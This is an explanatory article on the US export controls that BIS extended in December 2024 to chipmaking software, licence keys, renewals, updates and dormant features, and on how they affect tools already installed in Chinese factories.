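# US export controls on software and licence keys for chipmaking equipment

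## How chipmaking tools depend on software, and how US law controls it

US export controls require companies to get government permission before they send certain chipmaking software, or the codes that activate it, to particular countries and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. In December 2024 BIS extended them to more of the software that engineers use to develop, produce or improve chipmaking tools. It also wrote into its regulations how exporters must treat software keys, the codes or files that let a customer run software or hardware.

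The controls mainly target China. Chinese chipmakers already run many American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and an export rule cannot bring back installed machines. But vendors may keep supplying software fixes, new features and renewed licence keys for years after a sale, and some analysts see restricting these deliveries as a way to limit tools already in China. Others doubt that it would work. Much of their argument concerns servicing as a whole, which includes spare parts and visiting engineers as well as software.

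### The tools and the programs behind them

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition tools lay down films of material. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and etch tools then remove the material the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection tools check for defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, with cleaning and heating steps in between. The most advanced scanners that Chinese chipmakers have in quantity are immersion DUV scanners, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water.

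Chipmaking tools work to very small tolerances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, covers deposition machines for insulating films 6 to 20 nanometres thick and etch machines that cut holes more than thirty times as deep as they are wide. Another group of etch tools in the rule can switch gases in under half a second while holding the wafer on a plate with ten or more separately controlled temperature elements, which no operator could do by hand.

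Control software runs on a chipmaking tool's own computers. It moves the wafer, opens the valves and follows the recipe, the stored list of settings for each step. The tool cannot run without this software, so the software normally comes with it. US regulations have a narrow category for such programs, called "operation software", in *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. The category covers only the minimum software necessary to operate equipment that the exporter may lawfully ship. The software must also be in object code, the compiled form that a computer runs and a person cannot easily read.

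Engineers use separate service and diagnostic software to calibrate a machine, read its error logs and test it after a repair. Vendors often restrict these programs, or the passwords to them, to their own staff, so a factory may be unable to realign a scanner it owns.

Computational lithography software mostly runs on ordinary servers, separate from the scanner. An immersion DUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, several times the width of the finest lines it prints. The light therefore spreads at the edges of the mask, and an unaltered copy of the design would come out distorted. The software predicts this distortion and changes the mask pattern and exposure settings to cancel it.

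Chip designers use electronic computer-aided design software (ECAD, also called EDA) to lay out circuits and chip packages before a factory makes anything. It was the only kind of chip software that BIS named as an example when it explained its new text on keys.

The effects of a cut-off would depend on the program. A company that lost its ECAD tools would struggle to finish new designs, but its factory could keep making existing ones. Losing computational lithography software would hamper work on new masks, but existing masks would remain usable. A machine without working control software cannot run. The law firm Covington's list of the rule's new software entries includes ECAD for certain advanced uses, computational lithography software, and software that raises the output of DUV scanners. It does not list control software for running a tool as a separate category.

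### Keys, updates, upgrades and dormant features

A software key is commonly a small file containing a list of the features the customer has paid for, an expiry date, and an identifier for one machine or server, such as a serial number. The vendor adds a digital signature, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents with a secret number that only the vendor holds. When the program starts, it checks the signature and expiry date, confirms that the identifier matches the machine, and unlocks the listed features. If somebody edits the date, the signature no longer matches and the program rejects the file. In larger companies, a central server often holds the keys and lends them to engineers, up to the number of users the company has paid for.

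A program that only checks a licence file on its own disk can run offline, so a vendor that wants to cut off a customer usually has to wait until the file expires. Programs that must report regularly to a vendor's server are easier to shut down, but a factory that keeps its machines off the internet may not accept them.

Whether and when a key expires depends on the contract for the software licence. This licence is the vendor's permission to use a program, whereas an export licence is the government's permission to send something abroad. Under a perpetual software licence, the key has no expiry date. The customer typically pays separately for maintenance, and if maintenance stops, the program keeps running in its last version, with any faults it had. A customer whose deliveries ended would therefore slowly fall behind. A fixed-term software licence ends on a set day, and the program, or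 the part of it that the key covers, then stops working unless the vendor issues a new key.

Vendors use the terms "software key", "update", "upgrade" and "dormant functionality" loosely, but a car can illustrate the differences. Suppose the car's navigation works only with a current subscription, and the manufacturer sends the owner a new code each year. That code is a software key, which lets the owner keep using a function the car already has. If the navigation screen begins to freeze and the manufacturer sends a correction, that is an update. If the manufacturer later sells a new version of the software that lets the car park itself, which it could not do before, that is an upgrade. Dormant functionality is a feature installed at the factory but switched off, such as seat heating that the first buyer did not want to pay for. The owner can buy a code to turn it on.

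The seat code and the navigation code can be the same kind of signed file, but they have different effects. The navigation code lets the owner keep using a feature they already had, while the seat code unlocks a new feature in a car that already runs. BIS similarly describes dormant functionality as something a customer typically buys for an item that is "already activated and useable", and it left keys that unlock such functionality out of its new paragraph on software keys.

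The law also distinguishes updates from upgrades. An exporter that relies on the software-update provision of eCFR § 740.13 may send only corrections of errors, and only to the customer that received the original program. The correction "may not enhance the functional capacities" of that program. This limit is easy to apply to a fix for a frozen navigation screen but harder to apply to a chip tool, where a correction to how a scanner moves its wafer stage could also let the machine print more wafers per hour.

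### How an export control works

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain US content or were made with US technology, software or tools. An item can fall under the EAR without needing an export licence, and BIS noted in *Commodity Jurisdiction* that most US commercial exports don't need one.

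The exporter starts by classifying the item. Every entry on the government's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code whose structure BIS explains in *Classify your item*. The first character is a number for the broad category, the second is a letter for the type of product, and the last three digits identify the entry. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. Codes that begin with 3D cover the related software, and codes that begin with 3E cover the related technology, which in the EAR means technical know-how. Items under the EAR that match no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually need no export licence.

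According to BIS, whether an exporter needs an export licence depends on the destination, the end user and the end use, as well as the item's code.

BIS keeps etch machines used specifically to make advanced-node chips, the more advanced chips that the controls target, under 3B001, and an exporter generally needs a licence to ship one to any customer in China. In the December 2024 rule, BIS moved some other etch machines to a new entry, 3B993, because factories also use them for less advanced chips and it judged that a countrywide licence requirement was not warranted. Whether a US-made machine in that entry needs a licence depends mainly on which company is buying it and what that company's factory produces.

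The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS identifies from State Department notices. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists China in D:5, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately.

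The Entity List is the best-known control on end users. It names organisations that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A listing adds export licence requirements and rules out most licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without an individual licence. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2025), BIS advises exporters to screen the parties to every transaction against the list and warns of criminal and civil penalties for breaches. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend such controls to affiliates of certain listed entities, but the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

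End use is the hardest of the four to check from a distance, because the same machine can make both permitted and restricted chips. The EAR therefore often make the duty depend on what the exporter knows. As the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), knowledge includes awareness that a restricted use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot escape the duty simply by not asking.

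Under Part 734, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". An engineer in California who emails a program or a key file to a factory in Shanghai has exported it. Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and a change of end user or end use within one country is an in-country transfer. An exception covers software sent under end-to-end encryption, but not files that the sender means to store in a D:5 country such as China, so it gives little help to a vendor with a Chinese customer.

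Running a program that arrived lawfully, in the same factory and for the same purpose, is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer, so the factory can keep running it without US permission. Each new key, update or upgrade that crosses a border is a new transaction, and BIS can require an export licence for it if the EAR cover the item. This power is the legal basis for the idea of using software to limit installed tools, but it works only where the tools need something new from abroad.

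### The controls from 2022 to 2024

The December 2024 rule added to a system of chip controls that BIS began in October 2022, when it restricted advanced computing chips and the equipment essential to making them, and limited how far US persons could support the development or production of certain chips in China. BIS (2023) later extended the 2022 controls to Macau because of the risk that goods would pass from there into China. In October 2023 it added more equipment and applied the equipment controls to all of Country Group D:5. By late 2024, BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on US technology, and that China was funding its own toolmakers to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. It responded in December 2024 with controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, by Morgan Lewis's count, and 140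 additions to the Entity List. BIS said the package was meant to impair China's ability to produce advanced-node chips, which it linked to military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. It gave a more modest reason for the text on keys, saying that exporters needed to understand clearly what the controls covered, so that nobody gained unauthorised access to controlled software or hardware.

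## Which software the December 2024 rule controls

The December 2024 rule created three software entries, 3D992, 3D993 and 3D994, and revised an older one, 3D002. The four entries cover programs for designing chips, preparing masks, and building and running chipmaking tools. Only some of this software reaches a machine in a Chinese factory. To tell which, an exporter has to apply the EAR's definitions of "development", "production" and "use".

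### Developing, producing and using a tool

In part 772 of the EAR, "development" means the work before series production, such as design, prototypes and pilot runs. "Production" means manufacturing, including assembly, inspection and testing. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

The terms "development", "production" and "use" each apply to a particular item, which here is the etch machine and not the chips made on it. Software for the "production" of etch machines is software that a toolmaker runs in its own plant, for example to test a finished chamber. The program that opens the valves when a chipmaker processes a wafer is software for the machine's "use". An entry that covers only "development" and "production" therefore restricts companies that build the machines but has little effect on companies that own them.

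Entry 3D002 uses only the word "use", whose definition joins six activities with "and". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long read that "and" strictly for technology, so know-how counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six. If the same reading holds for software, a program that only diagnoses faults might not qualify, while a full package for running and servicing a machine more plausibly would. Elsewhere in the December 2024 rule, BIS avoided this problem by writing "or" when it barred certain supplies for the "operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of listed tools.

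### Software for building tools

Paragraph 3D992.a covers software for developing or producing the most tightly controlled tools. These include machines that grow thin crystal layers of silicon or silicon-germanium, many etch and deposition tools for advanced chips, the most precise scanners and some cleaning machines. The paragraph could cover software that simulates the plasma inside an etch chamber, or software that calibrates a scanner before it leaves the toolmaker's plant.

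Paragraph 3D993.a does the same for the tools in 3B993, which factories also use for less advanced chips. These include the less advanced immersion scanners, machines that heat a wafer above 1,000°C for under two milliseconds, and inspection tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller.

The third entry, 3D994, covers software for developing or producing two kinds of tool in 3B994. The first is the ion implanter, which fires charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties. The second is optical equipment that measures film thickness or the dimensions of tiny structures. This equipment falls under 3B994 only if it contains software designed for measuring non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional switches in advanced chips.

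These controls matter mainly to Chinese toolmakers, who need design and test software to build rival machines. A chipmaker that only wants to keep its existing tools running has little use for that software.

The December 2024 text covered any software for developing or producing the listed tools, but BIS has since changed the wording. In the version of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* dated 12 August 2026, paragraphs 3D992.a and 3D993.a and entry 3D994 refer to software "specially designed" for that purpose, although the headings of 3D992 and 3D993 still lack the phrase. The EAR's long definition of this phrase broadly excludes general-purpose programs, such as a spreadsheet that a toolmaker uses. BIS also widened 3B993 and 3B994, which now include specially designed components and accessories as well as whole machines. Software for designing a replacement part can therefore fall under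 3D993.a or 3D994, which could affect Chinese firms that make spares for imported tools.

### Software for designing chips and masks

Paragraph 3D992.b covers ECAD tools for putting several chips into one package. AI processors commonly combine logic chips with stacks of high-bandwidth memory this way. The paragraph applies only if the software offers floor planning (deciding where each chip sits) and lets engineers design or simulate the chips and the package together. Without joint simulation, a design team might discover only after manufacture that signals fade or interfere with each other on their way between chips. BIS described the paragraph as controlling software that supports "complex 3D floorplans" and runs advanced simulations. The legal text doesn't include those qualifiers, so it could also cover simpler products.

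Paragraph 3D993.b covers ECAD software for multipatterning, a technique for printing patterns finer than a scanner can produce in one exposure. The factory splits a dense layer between two or more masks and prints them one after another, so that the lines from the second mask land in the gaps left by the first. The software assigns each shape to a mask, putting shapes that are too close together on different masks. If three shapes are all too close to each other, two masks are not enough, and the designer must move a shape or add a third mask.

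Paragraph 3D993.c covers computational lithography software for masks used in DUV scanners. BIS named three techniques. Optical proximity correction changes the edges of the shapes on a mask to offset the distortion the light will cause. Inverse lithography works backwards from the pattern the factory wants on the wafer to a mask that would produce it. Hotspot correction finds and alters places where lines are likely to merge or break. BIS wrote that in some cases the software also serves as a digital model of the factory, which lets engineers tune the whole process very precisely.

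Before December 2024, the control on computational lithography covered only software for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) masks, which deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners do not use. BIS judged that this left a gap, because the uncontrolled software could let a DUV scanner print features smaller than 40 nanometres. It could also help factories split layers for multipatterning.

The standard formula for a scanner's resolution shows where the software matters:

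smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, is 1.35 on the best immersion scanners. The wavelength is 193 nanometres. Both are fixed once the machine is built. K depends on the rest of the process, including the mask, the illumination and the light-sensitive coating, and physically cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. Lowering K from 0.40 to 0.28 shrinks the smallest feature from about 57 nanometres to 40, and computational lithography is one of the main ways to do this without buying a new scanner.

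The ECAD tools and computational lithography programs are used to create new chip designs and masks, so restricting them limits which new chips an installed scanner can make.

### Software that improves a working scanner

Paragraph 3D993.d applies much more directly to installed tools. It covers software designed or modified to increase the number of wafers that certain scanners process per hour by more than 1%. BIS added it, along with matching controls on hardware and know-how, to stop companies from working around the limits on new scanners by increasing the output of old ones. Output matters particularly with multipatterning, since a layer that takes two exposures occupies the scanner for roughly twice as long.

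The 1% threshold is low, at two and a half wafers an hour on a scanner that prints 250. The gain can also be "averaged over any time interval", so a short burst of faster printing could be enough. It is less clear how the paragraph applies to a software fix that stops a scanner from crashing. The fix could easily raise average output over a month by more than 1%, but an exporter might argue that the vendor designed it for reliability rather than speed.

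The relevant scanners are those in 3B001.f.1 and 3B993.f.1. To fall under 3B993.f.1, a scanner must be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, which BIS calculates from the resolution formula with K set at 0.25. A scanner that prints through air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so one using 193-nanometre light can print features no smaller than about 48 nanometres and falls outside the entry. The scanner's overlay, which is the error in aligning one layer with the layer below on the same machine, must also be more than 1.5 and no more than 2.4 nanometres. Scanners with the same resolution and an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less fall under 3B001. Immersion scanners with an overlay above 2.4 nanometres are in neither paragraph, so 3D993.d doesn't cover software that speeds them up.

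By August 2026 BIS had added two more paragraphs on software that improves immersion scanners. In the eCFR text, 3D992.c covers software that reduces the size of the smallest feature a scanner can print and brings overlay down to 1.5 nanometres or less. 3D993.e covers software that reduces the feature size and brings overlay to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. In effect, they apply to software that would improve an installed scanner enough to move it into a more tightly controlled class.

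Both new paragraphs refer to the smallest feature "specified by" the scanner entries. For 3B993, the EAR calculate that feature's size with K fixed at 0.25, so on a literal reading only a different wavelength or lens could change it, and software changes neither. The paragraphs make better sense if BIS means the features that a scanner prints in practice. Software must also improve both the smallest feature size and the overlay to qualify, so the paragraphs would not cover a program that improved only the overlay.

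### Software for running a tool

Entry 3D002 covers software specially designed for the "use" of tools in paragraphs a to f of 3B001 or test equipment in 3B002. Paragraphs a to f include machines for growing crystal layers, ion implantation, etching, deposition, wafer handling and lithography. The entry covers these tools' control software, and also their service software if BIS does not require all six activities in the definition of "use".

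Before the December 2024 rule, the entry had special licence requirements for certain tools' software going to Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS replaced these with one national security control on the whole entry. That control comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than forty countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. On BIS's country chart, it applies to China and almost every other destination except Canada.

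BIS justified the change by calling the Wassenaar control broader. That control covers more countries, but its list of tools is shorter in one respect. The revised entry stops at paragraph f of 3B001, while the old requirements also mentioned paragraphs j to p, which included annealing and cleaning machines.

Moving tools out of 3B001 had a similar effect. BIS moved its less advanced immersion scanners to 3B993, along with a type of etch machine for deep, narrow holes and two kinds of deposition machine. No 3D entry in the August 2026 text names software for using a tool in 3B993 or 3B994, so the control software for one of the moved scanners probably falls under EAR99, unless it raises output or precision enough to meet 3D993.d or 3D993.e. A vendor may then not need an export licence to send it to an ordinary Chinese factory, even though a program that made the same scanner slightly faster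 would be on the control list.

### When an exporter needs an export licence

An exporter needs a licence to send 3D992 software to anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5, whatever the recipient makes. The requirement doesn't apply to "deemed exports", which occur when a company shows controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States. A Californian toolmaker therefore doesn't need a licence under this provision to let a Chinese engineer on its staff work with the software, but it does need one to send the same files to China. A separate worldwide control covers software for two especially sensitive types of etch machine.

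The licence requirement for 3D993 and 3D994 is much narrower. Under section 742.6(a)(11) of the EAR, it applies to companies that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS uses this mark for companies that support, or could support, China's production of advanced-node chips. An unmarked Chinese factory needs no licence under this section to buy computational lithography software for DUV masks. For most buyers, the effect of the control depends on BIS identifying the right factories.

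The end-use control in section 744.23 partly fills the gap. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 software, if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a facility in Macau or Country Group D:5 that makes advanced-node chips. "Production" here refers to the chips, so control software for an etch machine counts, even though it is only "use" software for the machine itself. If the exporter doesn't know whether the facility makes advanced-node chips, it still needs a licence for software in the 3D entries, but this requirement does not cover EAR99 software.

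Advanced-node chips, for this purpose, fall into three groups:

- Logic chips with non-planar transistors, or made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less.
- NAND flash memory chips with at least 128 layers.
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

A facility is normally one building. If a bridge or tunnel joins it to a building that makes advanced-node chips, BIS treats the two buildings as one facility unless the exporter can resolve that warning sign, for instance with a written opinion from BIS on the factory's production process. The factory provisions do not cover companies with the Footnote 5 mark because their Entity List entries already require a licence.

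BIS also clarified in the December 2024 rule that section 744.23 covers ECAD, and related programs that simulate how transistors behave, when the exporter knows that a customer will use them to design an advanced-node chip for production in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the designer is in another country. Under a separate part of the section, an exporter needs a licence to send any item on the control list, including ordinary listed software, for developing or producing most kinds of chipmaking equipment in China.

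Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do with items that are not subject to the EAR. A US person needs a licence to ship, service or help to supply certain foreign-made items for Macau or Country Group D:5. The December 2024 rule matched one part of this control to the country-wide rules on tools, so that part now covers foreign software that meets the description of 3D992, regardless of the end user. It does not list 3D993, 3D994 or 3D002, so an American broker could arrange the sale of a foreign computational lithography program to an older Chinese factory without breaching it. Another part of the section restricts support for factories that make advanced-node chips. Individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries are exempt from these restrictions, so the section mostly affects companies and Americans who work for Chinese firms.

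For exports to Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, BIS ruled out every licence exception for these entries except one for US government purposes. The software-update provision in section 740.13 is a licence exception, so a vendor that needs a licence to send software in one of these entries to China cannot use it, even to correct errors.

BIS created an exception for listed factories that do not currently make advanced-node chips, and made one company eligible for it. The company can receive some older equipment and related items, but nothing in 3D992, 3D993 or 3D994. It also may not use these items to operate, maintain or repair tools that BIS associates with advanced production, including tools it already has. This limit covers spare parts as well as software.

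The table lists the entries as of August 2026. The controls on end use and on listed companies can add a licence requirement for items in any row.

| Entry | What the software does | Destinations or users covered | Bearing on installed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D002 | Runs tools in 3B001.a to f and 3B002 | Almost all countries, including China | Direct, when a factory needs a new copy or version |
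| 3D992.a | Helps toolmakers design and build the most tightly controlled tools | Anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Slight |
| 3D992.b | Designs packages that hold several chips | Anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5 | None on the tools; limits new designs |
| 3D992.c (added later) | Gives immersion scanners finer features and overlay of 1.5 nm or less | Anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Direct |
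| 3D993.a | Helps toolmakers design and build 3B993 tools | Footnote 5 companies | Slight, mainly through spare parts |
| 3D993.b | Designs chips for multipatterning | Footnote 5 companies | Indirect, through new designs |
| 3D993.c | Corrects patterns on DUV masks | Footnote 5 companies | Indirect, through new masks |
| 3D993.d | Raises the output of certain scanners by more than 1% | Footnote 5 companies | Direct |
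| 3D993.e (added later) | Gives immersion scanners finer features and overlay of 1.5 to 2.4 nm | Footnote 5 companies | Direct |
| 3D994 | Helps toolmakers design and build certain ion implanters and measuring tools | Footnote 5 companies | Slight, mainly through spare parts |

### Compliance dates and later changes

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the software entries. The new text on software keys, in section 734.19, applied from 2 December.

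BIS amended and clarified the December 2024 rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025. It gave exporters until 31 January to comply with its new requirements and extended the deadline for public comments on the December 2024 rule from 31 January to 14 March.

Some companies still rely on a temporary general licence, a standing permission that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included in the December 2024 rule. The licence relaxes the toolmaking part of section 744.23 for Chinese suppliers that make parts or equipment at the direction of a company based in the United States or certain partner countries. It covers software under 3D994 and 3D993.b to d, and some software under 3D993.a. BIS set it to expire on 31 December 2026.

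According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, BIS's regulatory plan included the export measures in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. One of these was to close loopholes in the controls on sub-systems for chipmaking tools. BIS aimed to finish by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

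## How the rule treats keys, renewals, updates and dormant features

A factory that owns a lawful copy of a program may still need a code from the vendor to run it. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered these codes, called software keys, in a new paragraph (b) of section 734.19 of the EAR. An exporter needs an export licence for a key whenever it would need one for the product the key unlocks. The paragraph covers renewals but not keys for dormant functionality. Updates and upgrades fall under other parts of the EAR.

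### Passwords and software keys

Section 734.19 used to deal only with "access information", meaning passwords, decryption keys and network codes that open encrypted technology or software. BIS moved that text into paragraph (a). If a Chinese company has an encrypted copy of a controlled program that it may not receive, a vendor that emails it the decryption key in effect hands over the program. The vendor therefore needs an authorisation comparable to the one for the program itself. Paragraph (a) applies only if the sender knows that the transfer would release the program without a required authorisation.

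The program on the factory's server is often unencrypted but checks for a valid licence file before it starts. Such a file decrypts nothing, so it is not access information. It may not be software either, because the EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A file that holds only a serial number, an expiry date and a digital signature contains no instructions. BIS acknowledged that the old section did not address keys that give access without being access information.

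Paragraph (b) fills this gap and has no knowledge test of its own. The exporter's knowledge still matters when the control on the product depends on it, as with the end-use controls on factories that make advanced-node chips.

BIS did not define "software key" beyond giving "software license key" as another name for it. A key file a vendor emails to a customer clearly qualifies. It is harder to classify the signal a program receives when it checks with the vendor's server that a subscription is still valid.

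### What paragraph (b) requires

A software key has the same ECCN as the software it unlocks. A key for ECAD software for designing several chips and their shared package falls under 3D992, and a key for computational lithography software for DUV masks falls under 3D993. A key that renews an existing right to use the software has the same ECCN as the original key.

The exporter then needs the same level of authorisation for the key as for the product. In BIS's example, a company on the Entity List uses software in 5D992, an entry for certain encryption programs. A vendor that needs an export licence to send the company the software also needs one to release the key. BIS added that this applies even if the company had access before and needs the key only to keep using the software. When a factory renews a fixed-term software licence, the program is already on its computers, so the key may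 be the only thing that crosses the border. Without this provision, the vendor could have argued that it was exporting nothing of substance.

A BIS export licence for a product normally covers its keys as well, although BIS can exclude keys from a particular licence or require separate approval for them. The regulation extends the authorisation for the product to "the corresponding software license key". BIS's explanation of the rule, but not the regulation itself, limits this cover to the life of the export licence and excludes upgrades. BIS export licences usually run for four years, so a vendor with a licence for a program that uses annual keys could send several renewals before it had to apply again.

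Export controls imposed after a sale apply to keys issued later. If a vendor sold a program without needing an export licence, and BIS then adds the customer to the Entity List or the program to the control list, the vendor needs a licence for the next key. For example, a vendor may have sold computational lithography software for DUV masks to a Chinese chipmaker before the rule without needing an export licence. Since 31 December 2024, it has needed one to renew the key if the customer has the Footnote 5 mark, even if the program on the customer's server has not changed. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to individual companies, as it did with chip design software in 2025.

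The rule does not affect keys the customer already holds. A factory with eight months left on its key can keep using the program for those eight months. Paragraph (b) also does not require a vendor to switch anything off.

The outcome is less clear if BIS lists a company while its supplier still holds a valid export licence. The provision on later controls covers only products that needed no authorisation at the time of the first export. BIS can suspend or revoke an export licence, but paragraph (b) does not do so automatically.

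Paragraph (b) applied from 2 December 2024, four weeks before exporters had to comply with the new software entries. During those four weeks, it affected only keys for products that already needed an export licence.

### Which code fits a key for a machine

BIS gave two different classifications for keys that unlock hardware. *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a key the same ECCN as the hardware. A key for an etch machine in 3B001 would therefore also fall under 3B001, although 3B codes are for equipment. In its explanation of the rule, BIS instead gave the key the corresponding software code. In its example, a key for encryption hardware in 5A992 falls under 5D992.

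That method works well for encryption products, because the two codes share their last three digits and cover related products. Chipmaking tools have no pair of codes that match as closely. Replacing the B in 3B001 with a D gives 3D001, which covers software for developing or producing equipment, whereas the key lets a factory run a machine. 3D002 matches the key's function best, but it excludes software for using some 3B001 tools, such as certain cleaning machines.

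The less advanced immersion scanners in 3B993 raise the same problem. An exporter who matched the digits would put a key for one of them in 3D993. But that entry does not mention the ordinary software that runs the scanners, so an exporter who classified the key by its function could conclude that it is EAR99.

The text does not settle which method is right. This has limited practical effect because paragraph (b) separately requires the same level of authorisation for the key as for the hardware. A vendor generally needs an export licence to send an advanced etch machine to any factory in China, so it also needs one for a key that lets the factory run that machine. For a 3B993 scanner, the vendor needs a licence for the key if the customer has the Footnote 5 mark or if an end-use control applies. The choice of code can still affect the vendor's paperwork and which licence exceptions it can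 consider.

### Keys for dormant features

Note 2 to paragraph (b) excludes "keys that unlock dormant functionality in an item". A client note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains the treatment of new keys and renewals but does not mention this exclusion.

BIS's existing policies on dormant features vary by product category, and it wrote Note 2 so that the new paragraph would not change them. The treatment of encryption is the most explicit. The EAR directly control "cryptographic activation tokens", which have their own entry on the control list. These tokens switch on encryption that a product already contains and so bring the product under control. The entries for chipmaking tools have no general provision for items that unlock features.

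Suppose a scanner arrived in China with a faster printing mode installed but switched off, and the factory now wants to buy the key to turn it on. Paragraph (b) does not apply, but the vendor may still need an export licence. If the key comes with a program that installs or adjusts the faster mode, the program could fall under 3D993.d, which covers software that raises a scanner's output. If the vendor sends only a string of characters, it could argue that it is not sending software. A physical key that plugs into the machine could fall under 3B993.f.3, the matching paragraph for hardware.

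Unlocking a dormant feature can also change a machine's classification. BIS noted that extra features sometimes make an uncontrolled item controlled or move an item to a higher level of control. For example, an immersion scanner with an overlay of 2.6 nanometres is outside both of the main scanner paragraphs. If a key unlocked a correction system that brought the overlay down to 2.3 nanometres, the scanner would meet the description in 3B993. The scanner is already in the factory, so the change doesn't make its continued use unlawful. But the vendor would have to apply the new classification to later keys that let the factory run the scanner, and to any sale of the scanner to another Chinese factory.

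The end-use and Entity List controls are a further limit, because they can cover any item subject to the EAR, whether a physical product, software or technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for certain activities, including operating an item, and BIS could argue that an unlocking code is such information. A cautious vendor would therefore ask BIS before sending a code to a listed factory.

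A key that renews access is not always easy to distinguish from one that unlocks a dormant feature. Suppose the factory buys the faster printing mode for one year. The first key unlocks dormant functionality, so paragraph (b) does not cover it. The following year's key renews an existing right to use the feature, so paragraph (b) appears to cover it, even though both keys may be the same type of file and switch on the same function. A vendor may also issue a single file that extends the customer's basic software licence and adds a new option. Paragraph (b) would presumably cover the renewal, but BIS did not explain how to treat a mixed file.

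The exclusion has an odd effect on installed tools. Under paragraph (b), a vendor can need an export licence for a key that only keeps a program running, but the paragraph does not apply to a key that makes a working machine more capable. BIS has other ways to control the delivery of a key that adds capability, but they depend on the facts of each case. Paragraph (b) alone therefore can't be relied on to stop the improvement of Chinese tools.

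### Corrections and upgrades

An update is software, so the EAR cover it regardless of section 734.19. If the vendor needed no export licence for the original program and nothing has changed, it usually needs none for a correction. A vendor may therefore freely send a fix for the control software of a less advanced scanner to a Chinese factory that makes older chips and is not on the Entity List.

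If the program needs an export licence, a vendor with a Chinese customer usually cannot rely on the section 740.13(c) exception for error corrections. BIS ruled this out in section 740.2(a)(9)(i), which covers associated software in 3D001 and 3D003 as well as in 3D002 and the three new entries.

The restriction has a small gap because it applies only to software "associated" with a particular set of tools. That set includes most advanced etch and deposition machines and scanners, but not everything in 3B001. For example, it excludes the ion implanters in 3B001.b. On a literal reading, a vendor could still use the exception to correct faults in the software that runs one of these implanters, provided that the factory is not on the Entity List and the correction adds no new capability.

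Software for AI chips gets more lenient treatment. A neighbouring paragraph, 740.2(a)(9)(ii), also restricts licence exceptions for advanced computing chips and related software, but still allows the exception for corrections. A vendor may therefore be able to send China a bug fix for controlled AI chip software without an individual export licence, which a vendor of software for advanced etch machines cannot do.

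For a factory on the Entity List, even a minor correction to an EAR99 program usually needs an export licence. BIS has a limited exception for listed factories without advanced-node production. A supplier using it must notify BIS 45 days before each export and give the item's description, price and expected shipping date. To renew an annual key under the exception, the supplier would have to give notice well before the old key expired. An urgent correction would have to wait at least 45 days.

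The rule makes no special allowance for upgrades. The exporter has to classify the new version by what it can do, and that version may fall under a stricter entry than the one it replaces.

BIS also added warning signs that cover servicing in general, including upgrades. One is a request to install, maintain or upgrade a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, which would normally require an export licence. Another is the same kind of request for a machine that may have reached its owner without a required licence. In either case, the vendor must resolve the doubt before it goes ahead.

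### Five deliveries to one factory

Suppose a Chinese factory bought American tools and software in 2023, when the vendors needed no export licence. BIS then adds the factory to the Entity List, with an entry that covers all items subject to the EAR. The table shows what the vendors can do after the listing.

| What the factory wants | Does the vendor need an export licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
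| A key for another year of a fixed-term program | Yes | Paragraph (b) covers renewals, including those for existing users |
| To keep running a program under a perpetual software licence | No | The vendor sends nothing, and running the program is not an export |
| A correction for a program that crashes | Yes | The correction is software, and the exception for updates is not available |
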